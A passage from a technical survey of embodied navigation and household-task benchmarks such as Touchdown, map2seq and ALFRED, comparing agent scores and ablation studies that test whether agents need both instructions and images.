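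Mehta and colleagues added all 29,641 Touchdown panoramas to StreetLearn, after reviewers had checked them for faces, licence plates and other personal information and blurred what they found. They then rebuilt the two best 2019 models. The rebuilt models scored 12.8% on navigation and 36.7% on location accuracy at 80 pixels, both slightly above the original scores. LingUNet did about as well on the unblurred images, so the blurring does not appear to hurt performance.

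### map2seq: directions written from a map

A second dataset, map2seq, uses the same streets, but its writers saw each route only on a map, without street names or photographs. Schumann and Riezler (2020), in *Generating Landmark Navigation Instructions from Maps as a Graph-to-Text Problem*, asked these workers to direct an imaginary tourist. They wanted examples for training a system that writes directions, but the texts also work as a navigation benchmark.

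Other workers checked the directions by following them in Street View, and a set of directions passed if the worker stopped within 25 metres of the goal. This produced 7,672 instructions averaging 55 words. Unlike Touchdown, map2seq has no hidden bear to find, so it tests only navigation.

Writers could name the shops and other landmarks on their map, and their texts contain fewer visual descriptions. In a sample of 25, seven included a condition such as "until you come to a garden", compared with 21 of 25 sets of Touchdown directions. Touchdown's writers were moving down the street as they wrote, which probably made such conditions more natural to write.

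The map2seq routes are also easier to follow. The agent starts facing the right way, and every route is the shortest path to its goal, which leaves fewer sensible choices at each junction. Agents usually score higher on map2seq than on Touchdown, so the two scores shouldn't be compared as if the tasks were equally hard.

### What happens on unseen streets

Touchdown's original test uses new instructions but may reuse streets from training. *Analyzing Generalization of Vision and Language Navigation to Unseen Outdoor Areas* (Schumann and Riezler, 2022) draws a boundary across lower Manhattan, trains agents on one side and tests them on the other, discarding routes that cross it.

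Their own agent, ORAR, fell from 29.1% on the original Touchdown test to 14.9% on unseen streets. On map2seq, the same version fell from 41.7% to 30.3%. Earlier agents almost never succeeded on unseen streets. The best type of navigator in 2019 fell from 11.8% to 1.9% on Touchdown.

ORAR took two extra inputs from the street graph, the network of linked panoramas, rather than from the photographs. One was the junction type, the number of streets leading from the agent's position. The other was the change in the agent's heading since its last step, which compensated for a flaw in the software. After each forward move, Touchdown automatically turns the agent to face the onward street closest to its old heading. At a T-junction, this can turn the agent to the right before it has chosen to turn. If it then follows the instruction to turn right, it faces back the way it came.

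Schumann and Riezler removed the images and the junction type in turn and measured success on unseen streets:

| Inputs in addition to the directions | Touchdown | map2seq |
|---|---|---|
| Images and junction type | 14.9% | 30.3% |
| Junction type only | 9.5% | 30.5% |
| Images only | 4.3% | 7.1% |
| Neither | 2.8% | 5.5% |

Knowing the junction type, meaning how many streets meet at the current position, helped the agent far more than seeing the street did. On map2seq, the images made no difference when the agent had the junction type. An agent can follow "turn left at the second intersection" by counting junctions in the graph, without recognising anything in a photograph.

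An agent could work out the junction type by turning full circle on the spot, and people using Street View see arrows for the available directions. But this information exists only because the environment is a graph. A robot on a real street would have to recognise junctions from its sensors, and ORAR evidently could not recognise junctions reliably on new streets.

The researchers also tested three parts of the Touchdown route separately. They supplied the correct actions for two parts and left the third to the agent:

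| Part of the route, on unseen streets | With images | Without images |
|---|---|---|
| Turning the right way at the start | 84.1% | 60.5% |
| Choosing directions at junctions | 52.4% | 57.9% |
| Stopping in the right place | 35.2% | 34.0% |

The images helped mainly with the first turn. They made little difference to stopping, even though writers had described the stopping places in detail because the routes ended mid-block. ORAR may have judged when to stop largely by distance. Most full-length routes have 35 to 45 panoramas, and an agent succeeds if it stops one panorama early or late. An agent that always walked 40 panoramas along the correct route would stop correctly on 3 of the 11 lengths in that range, or 27%.

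Hiding the words for objects in both training and testing hardly changed ORAR's success rate either. So although Touchdown's instructions contain language closely tied to the surroundings, an agent could earn much of its score while ignoring that language.

Training on Touchdown and map2seq together raised ORAR's score on unseen Touchdown streets to 19.3%, but on map2seq the version without images still did about as well as the best version with images. Schumann and Riezler concluded that agents needed to train on more places rather than more instructions.

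### Language-model navigators

A weak image network could also explain why the photographs helped so little. *VELMA* (Schumann, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) used them differently, by describing the street to a language model in words. GPT-3 first lists the landmarks in the instructions, such as a blue bench. At each panorama, CLIP, an image model that scores how well a picture fits a caption, is used to check for those landmarks in five directions. A template turns the result into a sentence about a blue bench on the left, and another sentence reports any junction shown in the graph. The language model uses all of this to choose the next action.

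They also stopped the software from turning the agent automatically, which alone made the benchmark easier. When they retrained ORAR in the corrected environment, its success on unseen Touchdown streets rose from 14.9% to 19.1%, so part of the original difficulty did not come from language or vision.

GPT-4, with two worked examples and no further training, completed 10.0% of Touchdown's unseen development routes and 23.1% of map2seq's. LLaMA, a much smaller language model with 7 billion parameters, reached 26.4% and 47.5% on the unseen test routes after training on thousands of routes. Part of the gain came from letting the model act on its own choices during training and correcting it when it went wrong. The trained agent learned to handle warnings such as "if you see the bank, you have gone too far" by walking on until the bank appeared and then turning back.

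Schumann and colleagues repeated the image test with a simpler version of the trained agent. It completed 15.0% of Touchdown's development routes with no landmark reports, 20.8% with the original CLIP and 23.4% with a larger version of CLIP. The figures for map2seq were 37.8%, 39.2% and 41.3%. Better image recognition therefore helps on unseen streets, especially in Touchdown. But without visual information, the agent still achieved almost two-thirds of its best Touchdown score and about nine-tenths of its best map2seq score.

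*Loc4Plan* (Tian, Meng and colleagues, 2024) returned to a specialised network and trained it to estimate how far along the current block it was. It reached 18.2% on unseen Touchdown streets. *VLN-Video* (2024) also tried to expose agents to more places, using videos of driving, and reports that this extra training raised success on unseen Touchdown streets by 2.5 percentage points.

The highest scores come from agents that receive the images directly rather than text descriptions of them. *FLAME* (Xu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) adapted a model that accepts both text and images, training it first to describe single street views, then to summarise routes, and finally to navigate. The resulting agent completed 40.2% of the original Touchdown test routes. *Mem4Nav* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2025) raised this to 48.5% by adding a memory of where the agent had been, stored as a three-dimensional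 grid and a graph of landmarks.

All the scores below are test results for navigation alone:

| System | Touchdown, familiar streets | Touchdown, unseen streets | map2seq, familiar streets | map2seq, unseen streets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORAR (2022) | 29.1% | 14.9% | 41.7% | 30.3% |
| VELMA (2023) | 27.4% | 26.4% | 48.7% | 47.5% |
| Loc4Plan (2024) | 32.9% | 18.2% | 45.3% | 35.1% |
| FLAME (2024) | 40.2% | – | 52.4% | – |
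| FLAME with Mem4Nav (2025) | 48.5% | – | 60.4% | – |

VELMA has one of the lowest scores on familiar Touchdown streets and the highest on unseen ones, where its score is only about a percentage point lower. Its corrected environment gives it some advantage, but the small drop still fits Schumann and colleagues' suggestion that short text observations are harder to overfit than image features. The two highest scores in the table are for familiar streets, so they don't show whether FLAME would perform as well in a new neighbourhood.

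Xu and colleagues found further evidence that Touchdown and map2seq depend on vision to different degrees. FLAME uses a narrower view than earlier agents did. When the researchers gave ORAR the same narrow view, its Touchdown score fell from 29.6% to 21.3%, while its map2seq score stayed at about 48%.

The 48.5% figure is slightly uncertain because He and colleagues define success by Room-to-Room's rule, stopping within 3 metres of the goal, while Touchdown accepts stopping at any panorama directly linked to it. But their score for FLAME without the memory is identical to the one Xu and colleagues reported under Touchdown's rule, so He and colleagues may have used that rule in practice.

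FLAME with Mem4Nav was still the best system on both datasets in an August 2026 comparison published with *DaViNCi* (2026), a newer outdoor benchmark with moving elements and continuous movement. When this benchmark was converted to Touchdown-style steps, the same system completed 29% to 41% of routes, depending on the town.

None of these language-model navigators searches for the bear, so the 48.5% score isn't comparable to the human score of 92%, which required people to both reach the goal and find the bear. If the LingUNet from Retouchdown took over where FLAME with Mem4Nav stopped, and their errors were independent, the two together would find the bear about 18% of the time.

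## ALFRED: household tasks scored by the state of the room

*ALFRED* (Shridhar, Han and colleagues, 2019) introduced a benchmark that tests whether an agent can carry out household commands, such as to rinse off a mug and place it in the coffee maker. The agent works in simulated rooms where it can open drawers, slice vegetables, wash mugs and heat food, whereas in Room-to-Room and Touchdown it moves through photographs without changing anything. An episode succeeds if the right kinds of objects end up in the right places and conditions, whatever route the agent took.

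### Demonstrations first, instructions second

A program completed each task first, and people then described what they had seen it do. The rooms come from AI2-THOR, a household simulator, and include 30 kitchens, 30 bathrooms, 30 bedrooms and 30 living rooms. Each task combines a room, an object and usually a destination with one of seven task types:

| Task type | Example |
|---|---|
| Pick and place | Put a watch on the coffee table |
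| Pick two and place | Put two pencils in a drawer |
| Stack and place | Put a spoon in a bowl, then put the bowl on the table |
| Clean and place | Wash a cloth and put it on a shelf |
| Heat and place | Put a cooked potato slice on the counter |
| Cool and place | Put a chilled slice of lettuce on the counter |
| Examine in light | Look at a book under a lamp |

The program was a planner, which searches for a sequence of actions that leads to a goal. It had a complete record of where everything was and exact rules for what each action would do. Shridhar and colleagues gave it 2,685 combinations of task type, objects, destination and room. The planner solved each one three times, with the agent and the objects starting in different random positions, which produced 8,055 demonstrations averaging 50 actions. An agent being tested has none of the planner's information and sees only what is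 in front of its camera.

The researchers also tried to keep an agent from scoring well by ignoring the instructions and always carrying out the most common task. When they chose the next task, they favoured objects and rooms that had been rare so far. If apples were more common than plungers, for example, a plunger was more likely to come next.

Paid online workers then watched a video of each demonstration. A coloured bar below the video marked its segments, such as walking to a knife or heating a potato slice. The workers wrote one instruction per segment, addressed to a "smart robot", and a short goal summarising the whole task. At least three people described each demonstration, which gave 25,743 descriptions in total.

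People watching the same video often chose different words. In one bathroom scene, three workers called the same piece of cloth a rag, a pink towel and a red cloth. Other workers compared the three texts for each video, without seeing the video itself, and voted to remove any that described different actions, such as one that mentioned an egg instead of a potato. Grazioso and Suglia (2023), in *An Analysis of Visually Grounded Instructions in Embodied AI Tasks*, later found instructions that had passed this check but called an egg a potato or a "brown ball".

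### Thirteen actions and an object mask

The agent has thirteen actions, including one to stop. Five are for moving and looking: move ahead, rotate left, rotate right, look up and look down. The other seven change the room: pick up, put, open, close, switch on, switch off and slice.

For each of the seven actions that change the room, the agent must also mark the object it means in its current view with a mask, which is a set of pixels. The simulator picks the object whose true outline overlaps the mask best. To slice an apple, the agent therefore has to find it in the image, whereas in a text version of the task it could just name it. The agent doesn't have to work out how to grip the knife, because the simulator handles the physical movement.

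An episode ends if the agent takes more than 1,000 actions or if more than 10 of its actions fail. Walking into a wall or trying to pick up a countertop counts as a failed action. Some mistakes can't be undone. If the task is to put a clean whole apple in the refrigerator and the agent slices the only apple in the kitchen, it can no longer succeed.

These rules make it very hard to complete an ALFRED task by luck. An agent that chose random actions and random masks never completed a task, even when Shridhar and colleagues removed the limit on failed actions.

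### Scoring a hot potato slice

The task "Put a hot potato slice on the counter" has four goal conditions:

1. The room contains a potato slice.
2. A potato slice is hot.
3. A potato slice is on a counter top.
4. The same slice is both hot and on a counter top.

The goal-condition score is the share of these that hold at the end of the episode. The task counts as a success only if all four hold:

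| Final state of the room | Conditions that hold | Goal-condition score | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold slice on the counter | 1 and 3 | 50% | No |
| Hot slice still in the microwave | 1 and 2 | 50% | No |
| Hot slice in the microwave, cold slice on the counter | 1, 2 and 3 | 75% | No |
| Hot slice on the counter | All | 100% | Yes |

An agent can get partial credit without being halfway through the task. If the potato starts on the counter, slicing it there should satisfy both the first and third conditions, with no heating or carrying. ALFRED tasks have 2.55 goal conditions on average, so one lucky action can add a lot to the score.

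Both scores also have a path-weighted version, which works like SPL but compares the agent's number of actions with the demonstration's. For example, a goal-condition score of 50% becomes 25% if the agent takes twice as many actions as the demonstration.

Shridhar and colleagues also tested sub-goals separately. They moved the agent through the demonstration to a certain point, such as just after it had picked up the knife, then let it try the next sub-goal by itself. In unseen rooms, their model's path-weighted success rate was 89% for heating objects but only 22% for reaching the right location. Heating is easier partly because microwaves look much alike and the procedure is the same for any food.

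The average task has 7.5 sub-goals, so small error rates compound. An agent that completed each sub-goal 90% of the time, independently of the others, would complete only about 45% of tasks. To complete 91% of tasks, it would need to succeed on almost 99% of its sub-goals.

### Which words can affect the score

One worker's steps for the potato task specify a yellow-handled knife and a spot in front of a blue plate for the cooked slice. Neither detail can affect success, because any knife and any part of any counter top will do. Other workers specify the front left corner of a coffee table for a watch, or a book with *Probabilistic Robotics* on its cover. Most people would consider the wrong book a more serious mistake than the wrong corner, but ALFRED counts both as complete successes.

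Only some words directly affect success: those that identify the type of task, the class of object, the class of destination, any container that has to move with the object, and whether the object must be sliced. Nearly every word in the goal "Put a cooked potato slice on the counter" helps identify one of these, but most words in the much longer step-by-step instructions do not. Those words can still help indirectly, since an agent that knows the knife is on the table can find it sooner and has fewer chances to bump into things.

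This rule makes "put the mug by the sink" easier, because an ALFRED agent can take any mug in the room. Qian, He and colleagues (2026) say in *ESCAPE* that this lets their system concentrate on recognising categories instead of telling individual objects apart. While the system walks towards one potato, it also keeps checking whether another is within reach, and if so, it picks that one up instead. This saves steps in ALFRED, but it would be a mistake if the speaker wanted a particular potato.

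Colour words can occasionally matter. *AtomTree* (Zhai, Sha and Li, 2026) discusses the instruction to put a washed potato slice on "the white table". The simulator has no "white table" class, only ones such as dining table, side table and coffee table. If a room has a white dining table and a brown side table, the word "white" identifies the right class, and an agent that ignores it could fail. If the room has two dining tables and only one is white, the word makes no difference to the score.

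AtomTree plans to put the slice on "the table" and decides which object class that means only after it has looked around. In the example, the only table it finds is a dining table, so it uses that one. It does not check the colour, because the language model that makes its plans receives only the objects' names.

ALFRED is lenient about which object the agent uses, but it can be strict about the object's category. Cups and mugs are separate classes, as are bars and bottles of soap, even though people may call both "soap". *RePlan-Bot* (Gong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that spends a long time looking for a cup. A language model then changes the target to a mug because the agent has already seen one. This requires some grounding, since the right reading of "cup" depends on what is in the room, but the agent still only has to choose a category.

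### Scores from 2020 to 2026

The agents that Shridhar and colleagues presented with ALFRED in 2020 failed almost every task. The version that did best in seen rooms completed 4.0% of test tasks there and 0.4% in unseen rooms. Five people attempted 100 randomly chosen test tasks in unseen rooms, using a keyboard and mouse under the same restrictions as the agents. They completed 91%, so the instructions are generally good enough to follow.

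Qian and colleagues list the test scores of later systems that received both the goal and the steps:

| System | Seen rooms | Unseen rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Original baseline (2020) | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| MOCA (2020) | 26.8% | 7.7% |
| E.T. (2021) | 38.4% | 8.6% |
| ABP (2021) | 44.6% | 15.4% |
| FILM (2021) | 27.7% | 26.5% |
| Prompter (2022) | 51.2% | 45.3% |
| CAPEAM (2023) | 51.8% | 46.1% |
| ThinkBot (2023) | 62.7% | 57.8% |
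| DISCO (2024) | 59.5% | 56.5% |
| ESCAPE (April 2026) | 65.09% | 60.79% |

The early gains were mostly in familiar rooms. MOCA and E.T. turned the words and the current images into actions without keeping a map, and they did far worse in rooms they had not seen in training. FILM scored lower than ABP in seen rooms but did almost as well in unseen ones. It built a map of each room as it went, marking obstacles and recognised objects, and used ordinary path-planning software to move around. FILM also processed instructions differently from the earlier systems, so these scores alone don't show how much the map contributed.

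Several later systems kept this general design and added language models. Prompter uses one to predict where an object is likely to be, and ThinkBot uses one to fill in steps that the instructions leave out.

The path-weighted scores have risen too, but they are further from the human level. ESCAPE scores 46.8% in unseen rooms, compared with 26.9% for ThinkBot and 85.8% for people. ABP scored 1.1%, although it completed 15.4% of the tasks. *On the Limits of Evaluating Embodied Agent Model Generalization Using Validation Sets* (Kim, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2022) explains that ABP turns or moves its head at every step to get extra views, which probably accounts for most of its additional actions.

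Two systems published after ESCAPE scored lower. In May 2026, Gong and colleagues reported 52.05% in seen rooms and 47.61% in unseen rooms for RePlan-Bot. AtomTree followed in October with 39.92% and 41.20%, although it received only the goal and its planner was not trained on ALFRED. ESCAPE reached 61.24% and 56.04% when it also received only the goal. DISCO, ThinkBot and ESCAPE had all passed 50% by the time Zhai and colleagues described the best methods as still below it.

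ESCAPE lost less than five percentage points in unseen rooms when it wasn't given the step-by-step instructions. In 2020, one of the original models completed 2.7% of test tasks in seen rooms when given only the steps and 0.1% when given only the goal. Agents that can search a room and already know how to heat a potato need step-by-step directions much less, so most of the text that workers wrote for ALFRED now has little effect on the best scores.

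### Sorting instructions into seven templates

FILM treats an instruction as a form to fill in. Grazioso and Suglia describe five text classifiers, each based on the language model BERT, that choose answers from fixed lists. For "Put a cooked potato slice on the counter", the correct answers are:

- task type: heat and place
- object: potato
- destination: counter top
- movable container: none
- slice the object: yes

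The system then looks up a template for the task type. For heating, the template is to pick up the object, heat it in the microwave and put it at the destination. The classifiers connect the words to category names without using images of the room, and separate image models connect those names to pixels. Both steps are part of grounding, but only a label such as "potato" passes from the first to the second.

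The method suits ALFRED because every task belongs to one of the seven types. A household robot would also receive requests that fit none of them, such as wiping a table, and a system with seven templates would have to choose the wrong one. The method can also lose useful information. One instruction asks for the salt "inside the cabinet under the coffee machine", but the form has no field for where the salt is now, so an agent that relies on the form must search for the salt without that information.

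Grazioso and Suglia found that FILM's classifiers made at least one mistake in 19.6% of instructions for unseen validation rooms. They reduced this to 11.7% by training a single model to fill in all five fields. They then sorted their improved system's failures by hand. Of 821 episodes, 96 failed because of an object's name in the instruction, including 40 with unusual or wrong names and 24 with vague ones. In another 171, the object was out of sight, for example inside a drawer, and in 106 the system failed to interpret a description of an object's location.

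Qian and colleagues kept FILM's parser for ESCAPE so that they could compare the rest of their system fairly with earlier ones. Success in unseen test rooms rose from 26.5% for FILM to 60.8% for ESCAPE. Because both systems used the same parser, the gain came from mapping the room, recognising objects and moving more effectively.

ESCAPE divides the floor into a grid of 100 by 100 squares, each 25 cm wide. For each new camera image, it calculates where each square would appear in it and combines the visual features there with those already stored for that square. It then labels the squares with object categories. To pick up bread, it averages the stored features of the squares labelled "bread" and finds the pixels in the current image that match this average, which form a mask of the bread.

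The stored information was the most important part of the system. When Qian and colleagues stopped the system from using what it had stored at earlier steps, success in unseen validation rooms fell from 61.3% to 27.2%. Giving it perfect masks from the simulator raised success only to 63.8%.

Recognition was a much bigger problem two years earlier. The GPT-4-based system in *OPEx* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2024) completed 35.9% of tasks in unseen validation rooms, and 59.4% when given perfect object masks and distance measurements. The two tests are not identical, because ESCAPE does not estimate distances and received perfect masks only for handling objects. Still, a system of this kind now seems to lose rather little from errors in its masks.

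Qian and colleagues also sorted the outcomes of ESCAPE's validation episodes:

| Outcome | Seen rooms | Unseen rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 62.3% | 61.3% |
| Language error | 18.3% | 19.2% |
| Collision while moving | 6.5% | 11.6% |
| Failed interaction with an object | 9.0% | 5.6% |
| Object not found | 3.9% | 2.3% |

Language errors account for about half of all failures. In unseen rooms they cause 19.2% of episodes to fail, which is close to the parser's error rate of 19.6%, so apparently nearly every parsing mistake leads to a failed episode. Any system that uses this parser can therefore succeed at most about 80% of the time, however good its navigation and vision are. When ESCAPE parsed the instruction correctly, it succeeded about 76% of the time.

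RePlan-Bot is designed to correct such mistakes during the episode. A language model reviews the plan before the agent starts and again if a step takes too long. It can replace an object in the plan, as with the cup and the mug, or add a missing step such as opening a cabinet. Without these reviews, RePlan-Bot's success in unseen test rooms fell from 47.6% to 44.7%. This modest gain comes from a part of the problem that ESCAPE did not address.

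### Planning errors in long tasks

Zhai and colleagues argue that planning has become the main obstacle in long tasks. They studied the failures of FLARE, a system in which a language model writes the whole plan after seeing a few worked examples. When the correct plan had at most seven steps, planning errors caused 38.9% of failures and errors in handling objects caused 35.2%. When the correct plan was longer, planning errors caused 68.7% of failures.

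This result depends on how the system plans. A language model that writes each plan from scratch can omit steps or put them in the wrong order, especially in a longer plan. A template avoids these errors if the classifiers choose the right one, because its author has already worked out the steps. The result therefore doesn't show that planning errors of this kind would also dominate ESCAPE's long tasks. Still, turning the sentence into a plan is a major source of failure for both systems, and often the largest.

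AtomTree plans step by step, without templates or a complete plan at the start. At each step, a language model, DeepSeek-V3, receives the current sub-goal, the name of the object in the agent's hand, a list of the objects in view, and a record of everything the agent has seen and done. It then either splits the sub-goal into smaller ones or chooses an action. If the action fails, AtomTree returns to the larger sub-goal and replans it.

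Zhai and colleagues added these parts one at a time and measured success in unseen validation rooms:

| Version of AtomTree | Success |
|---|---|
| Chooses one action at a time | 14.0% |
| Can also split sub-goals | 24.7% |
| Also keeps a record of objects and actions | 40.2% |
| Also replans after failures | 42.4% |

The record made the largest difference. Without it, an agent that had just washed a lettuce planned to wash it again when given the sub-goal of putting "the washed lettuce" in the refrigerator. The 2020 baseline made the same kind of mistake, sometimes heating an egg in the microwave several times. A camera image often does not show whether a lettuce has been washed or an egg heated, so the agent has to remember its earlier actions to interpret a word like "washed" correctly.

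### Versions that change the task

Other benchmarks borrow ALFRED's tasks but change what the agent observes or does. Shi and colleagues used ALFWorld, a text version of ALFRED that Zhong and colleagues included in *SILG*, to study decision-making separately from vision and movement. Their system completed 73% of 134 ALFWorld games in unseen rooms, about twice its success rate on ALFRED's unseen validation tasks. ReAct, a simpler method, completed 66%.

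Success rose to 84% when people gave the agent more facts about how the simulated world works. Before that, the agent repeatedly failed to pick things up because it had not been told that it could hold only one object at a time. Much of what it lacked in ALFWorld was therefore knowledge of the simulator's rules, which are not in the instructions. These scores are from 2024, and current models would probably do better.

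EmbodiedBench, a 2025 collection of tests for vision-language models, also includes a version of ALFRED. Its agent sees images of the room and chooses from ready-made skills, such as finding a particular kind of object or picking it up. The software handles the detailed movements and the agent doesn't need to produce a mask, so this version tests whether a general model can choose the right sequence of skills.

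*AgentSpec* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reduced ALFRED to seven tasks, one of each type, to compare ways of adding memory and reasoning to language models. The agent has to put a bat on a bed, for example, or a box containing keys on a chair. It receives images and a list of the visible objects within 1.5 metres, and the list makes recognition easier. It is limited to 200 steps, compared with 1,000 in the original.

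The suite has only seven tasks, so a single success or failure changes the score by 14 percentage points. This makes it much better for examining how agents fail than for ranking them. In one episode, the agent had to put two pillows on a sofa. After placing the first, it saw that pillow, mistook it for the next target, and kept picking it up and putting it down. Chen, Shen and colleagues found that agents often lost track of what they had already done, although mistakes in recognising objects were also common in ALFRED.

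### How much a three-point lead means

Small differences between systems on the full benchmark are also unreliable. Kim and colleagues' model completed 13.8% of tasks in the unseen validation rooms, compared with 12.55% for ABP. In the unseen test rooms, their model completed 8.57% and ABP completed 15.43%. They also found that the success rate of one type of model varied by about three percentage points depending on the random numbers used in training.

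Such reversals may be partly due to the small number of rooms. The unseen validation split has 821 instructions but only four rooms, and the unseen test split has 1,529 instructions in eight rooms. An agent that keeps getting stuck behind the table in one of the four validation rooms may fail a large share of the episodes. The instructions also aren't independent, since about three describe each demonstration.

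Kim and colleagues suspect that they unknowingly fitted their design choices to the validation rooms. ALFRED makes this harder with the test rooms, because the correct answers are private and each account may submit results only once a week. But a team that gets a poor test score can still change its model and try again until the score improves. Kim and colleagues think this is common and that papers rarely report it. They suggest ranking methods by the average score of several training runs.

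Published scores for the same system can also differ. CAPEAM completed 43.17% of tasks in unseen test rooms when Gong and colleagues ran it themselves, but Qian and colleagues report 46.11%. The two papers also give different figures for FILM, 27.80% and 26.49%. ESCAPE leads ThinkBot in unseen rooms by 2.97 percentage points, about the size of the CAPEAM discrepancy, so this lead is weak evidence that ESCAPE is the better system. Its lead of more than 34 points over FILM is far too large for such discrepancies to explain.

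## Removing the words or the images: tests of whether both are needed

A model could score well on Room-to-Room, Touchdown or ALFRED by using mostly the words or mostly the images. To test for this, researchers remove one and measure how far the score falls.

### Training agents without one of their inputs

Thomason, Gordon and Bisk (2018), in *Shifting the Baseline*, tested the effect of removing the words or the images on Room-to-Room and on two question-answering benchmarks set in simulated buildings. The questions in IQUAD V1 are about whether an object is present, how many there are, or whether one is inside another. Those in EQA are about a single object, such as the colour of the bathtub. An agent has to go to the right place before it can answer, so the researchers tested navigation and answering separately.

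Their navigation models choose each action from four inputs:

a_t = M(V_t, L, a_{t−1}; W)

V_t is the current image, L is the instruction or question, a_{t−1} is the previous action, and W lists the actions that are currently possible. The researchers replaced the image, the language or both with zeros and retrained the model without changing its size or structure. They kept W as an input, so even a model without images had information about when a wall blocked its way.

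The table gives success rates, except for EQA, where the score is the remaining distance to the target and lower is better. THOR-Nav is the navigation part of IQUAD, in which the agent must approach a fridge, a garbage can or a microwave.

| Inputs | Room-to-Room, seen | Room-to-Room, unseen | THOR-Nav, seen | THOR-Nav, unseen | EQA, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words and images | 27.1% | 19.6% | 77.7% | 18.1% | 4.17 m |
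| Images only | 21.2% | 16.6% | 35.6% | 7.5% | 4.11 m |
| Words only | 23.0% | 22.1% | 4.0% | 3.5% | 4.64 m |
| Neither | 18.5% | 17.1% | 4.5% | 2.9% | 4.53 m |
| Random agent | 15.9% | 16.3% | 2.2% | 1.5% | – |

A random agent is too weak a baseline because it has learned nothing about the data. In Room-to-Room, even a model given neither words nor images beat the random agent. That model could learn that routes rarely turn left just after turning right, and roughly how many forward moves they contain. In seen THOR-Nav rooms, the full model beat the random agent by 75 percentage points but the images-only model by only 42. An agent that walked to any one of the three possible targets would be right about a third of the time, which is close to the images-only model's success rate.

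Question answering has the same problem. On EQA, the full model answered 64.0% of questions correctly, and always giving the most common answer scored 19.8%. A model that never saw the building scored 48.8%, partly because the answer to half of the questions about a bathtub's colour is "grey". Looking at the building therefore added about 15 points, rather than the 44 points that separate the full model from the most common answer. IQUAD randomised its rooms to prevent this. Its full model scored 88.3% in unseen rooms, while neither single-modality model scored above 44%, barely more than the 41.7% expected from guessing. IQUAD's results are therefore much better evidence that a model needs both the question and the scene.

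In unseen Room-to-Room buildings, the model surprisingly did better without images, but this result depended on the training method. The agent in those runs had practised only along the correct route. When Thomason and colleagues instead trained agents that acted on their own choices and learned the best next move from wherever they ended up, the full model succeeded in 21.8% of unseen episodes, compared with 13.9% for words only and 13.3% for images only. So the first full model had probably failed to learn how to use images in new buildings. But the best full model still did no better than the best words-only model (21.8% against 22.1%), which a researcher who tried only one training method would have missed.

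### Touchdown without the text

Chen and colleagues ran similar tests on both parts of Touchdown. For the task of finding the hidden bear, they trained a network that resembles LingUNet but never receives the description. On the development data, it came within 80 pixels of the bear in 13.9% of examples, compared with 32.8% for LingUNet. Choosing a random point succeeded in 0.6% of examples, and always choosing the average position in 4.2%.

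The network could do this well without a description because people don't hide bears at random. Trash cans were a common choice, and writers may also have favoured the tops of objects. Adding the description still more than doubled the accuracy and roughly quadrupled the consistency score, from 3.3% to 13.0%.

How much the description helps also depends on the network's design. A simpler network that attached the description to every part of the image reached 17.9%, four percentage points above the network without text. If Chen and colleagues had tested only this design, the description would have seemed of little use.

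The navigation results are in the paper's appendix, which appears to have two column headings swapped. These are the completion rates that fit its edit-distance scores:

| Agent, development routes | Words and images | Without words | Without images |
|---|---|---|---|
| RConcat | 9.8% | 7.3% | 0.2% |
| GA | 7.9% | 6.8% | 0.1% |

RConcat kept about three-quarters of its score without the directions, and GA kept more. Both models presumably learned to continue along the street and stop after a typical distance. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents gained relatively little from the text.

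Removing the images, on the other hand, reduced the 2019 agents' success to almost nothing. Schumann and Riezler later found that ORAR could still complete 13.3% of routes on familiar streets without images, but ORAR also received the number of streets at each junction. The 2019 agents did not, so without images they could not tell when they had reached a corner. Whether an agent needs vision therefore depends partly on what other information the software gives it.

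### ALFRED: heating needs no instruction, but finding does

Shridhar and colleagues trained one version of their ALFRED model without language and another without images. In seen test rooms, the plain version with both inputs completed 2.1% of tasks, compared with 0.2% without language and 0.0% without images. In unseen rooms, it completed 0.5%, compared with 0.2% for each of the others. With 1,529 test instructions, the unseen-room rates amount to about eight successes for the plain version and three for each of the others.

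The ALFRED paper concludes that both the words and the images are necessary. The scores in seen rooms support this to some extent, but those in unseen rooms provide very little evidence. The model fails almost every task there even with both inputs, so its score can't fall much when one is removed, and a small drop doesn't show that the input is unimportant. The same test would be much more informative on a system like ESCAPE, which completes about 61% of tasks in unseen rooms.

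The sub-goal tests, in which the agent attempts one stage of a task at a time, are more useful because the scores are higher. The table gives path-weighted success rates on validation tasks:

| Sub-goal | Seen, without language | Seen, with language | Unseen, without language | Unseen, with language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to a location | 28% | 49% | 17% | 21% |
| Pick up | 22% | 32% | 9% | 20% |
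| Put down | 71% | 80% | 31% | 51% |
| Cool | 89% | 87% | 75% | 94% |
| Heat | 87% | 85% | 86% | 88% |
| Clean | 64% | 82% | 13% | 21% |
| Slice | 19% | 23% | 8% | 14% |
| Switch on or off | 90% | 97% | 4% | 54% |
| Average | 59% | 67% | 30% | 45% |

When the heating test begins, the agent is already standing in front of a microwave with the food in its hand. It can infer what to do from the situation, whatever the food is, so it doesn't need an instruction. When the agent has to go somewhere, the current image usually doesn't show whether it should go to the table, the sink or the fridge, so it can learn this only from the instruction.

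The eight-point gap between the averages of 59% and 67% makes language look less important than it is for a whole task. The averages give heating the same weight as going to a location, although the potato task described earlier requires one round of heating and five trips. If the scores for going to a location in seen rooms were independent chances of success, an agent would complete all five trips 2.8% of the time with language and 0.2% of the time without it.

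Without images, the model scored below 2% on every sub-goal, which is unsurprising because it has to mark objects in a picture it isn't given.

### Hiding some of the words

Removing the whole instruction can't show which words matter. Zhu, Qi and colleagues (2021), in *Diagnosing Vision-and-Language Navigation*, took nine trained agents and hid particular words during testing. They hid either all the nouns or six direction words: left, right, back, front, forward and stop. For comparison, they also hid the same number of randomly chosen words. The table gives the range of losses as a share of each agent's normal success rate:

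| Words hidden | Six indoor agents | Three Touchdown agents |
|---|---|---|
| Nouns | 20–48% | 6–36% |
| As many random words | 8–35% | 15–55% |
| Direction words | 11–39% | 45–90% |
| As many random words | 3–14% | 8–23% |

Removing nouns cut one Touchdown agent's success rate by 36%, but removing random words cut it by 55%, so the first drop doesn't show that the agent depended on nouns in particular. The random words included some direction words, which the Touchdown agents relied on heavily. The indoor agents used both nouns and direction words.

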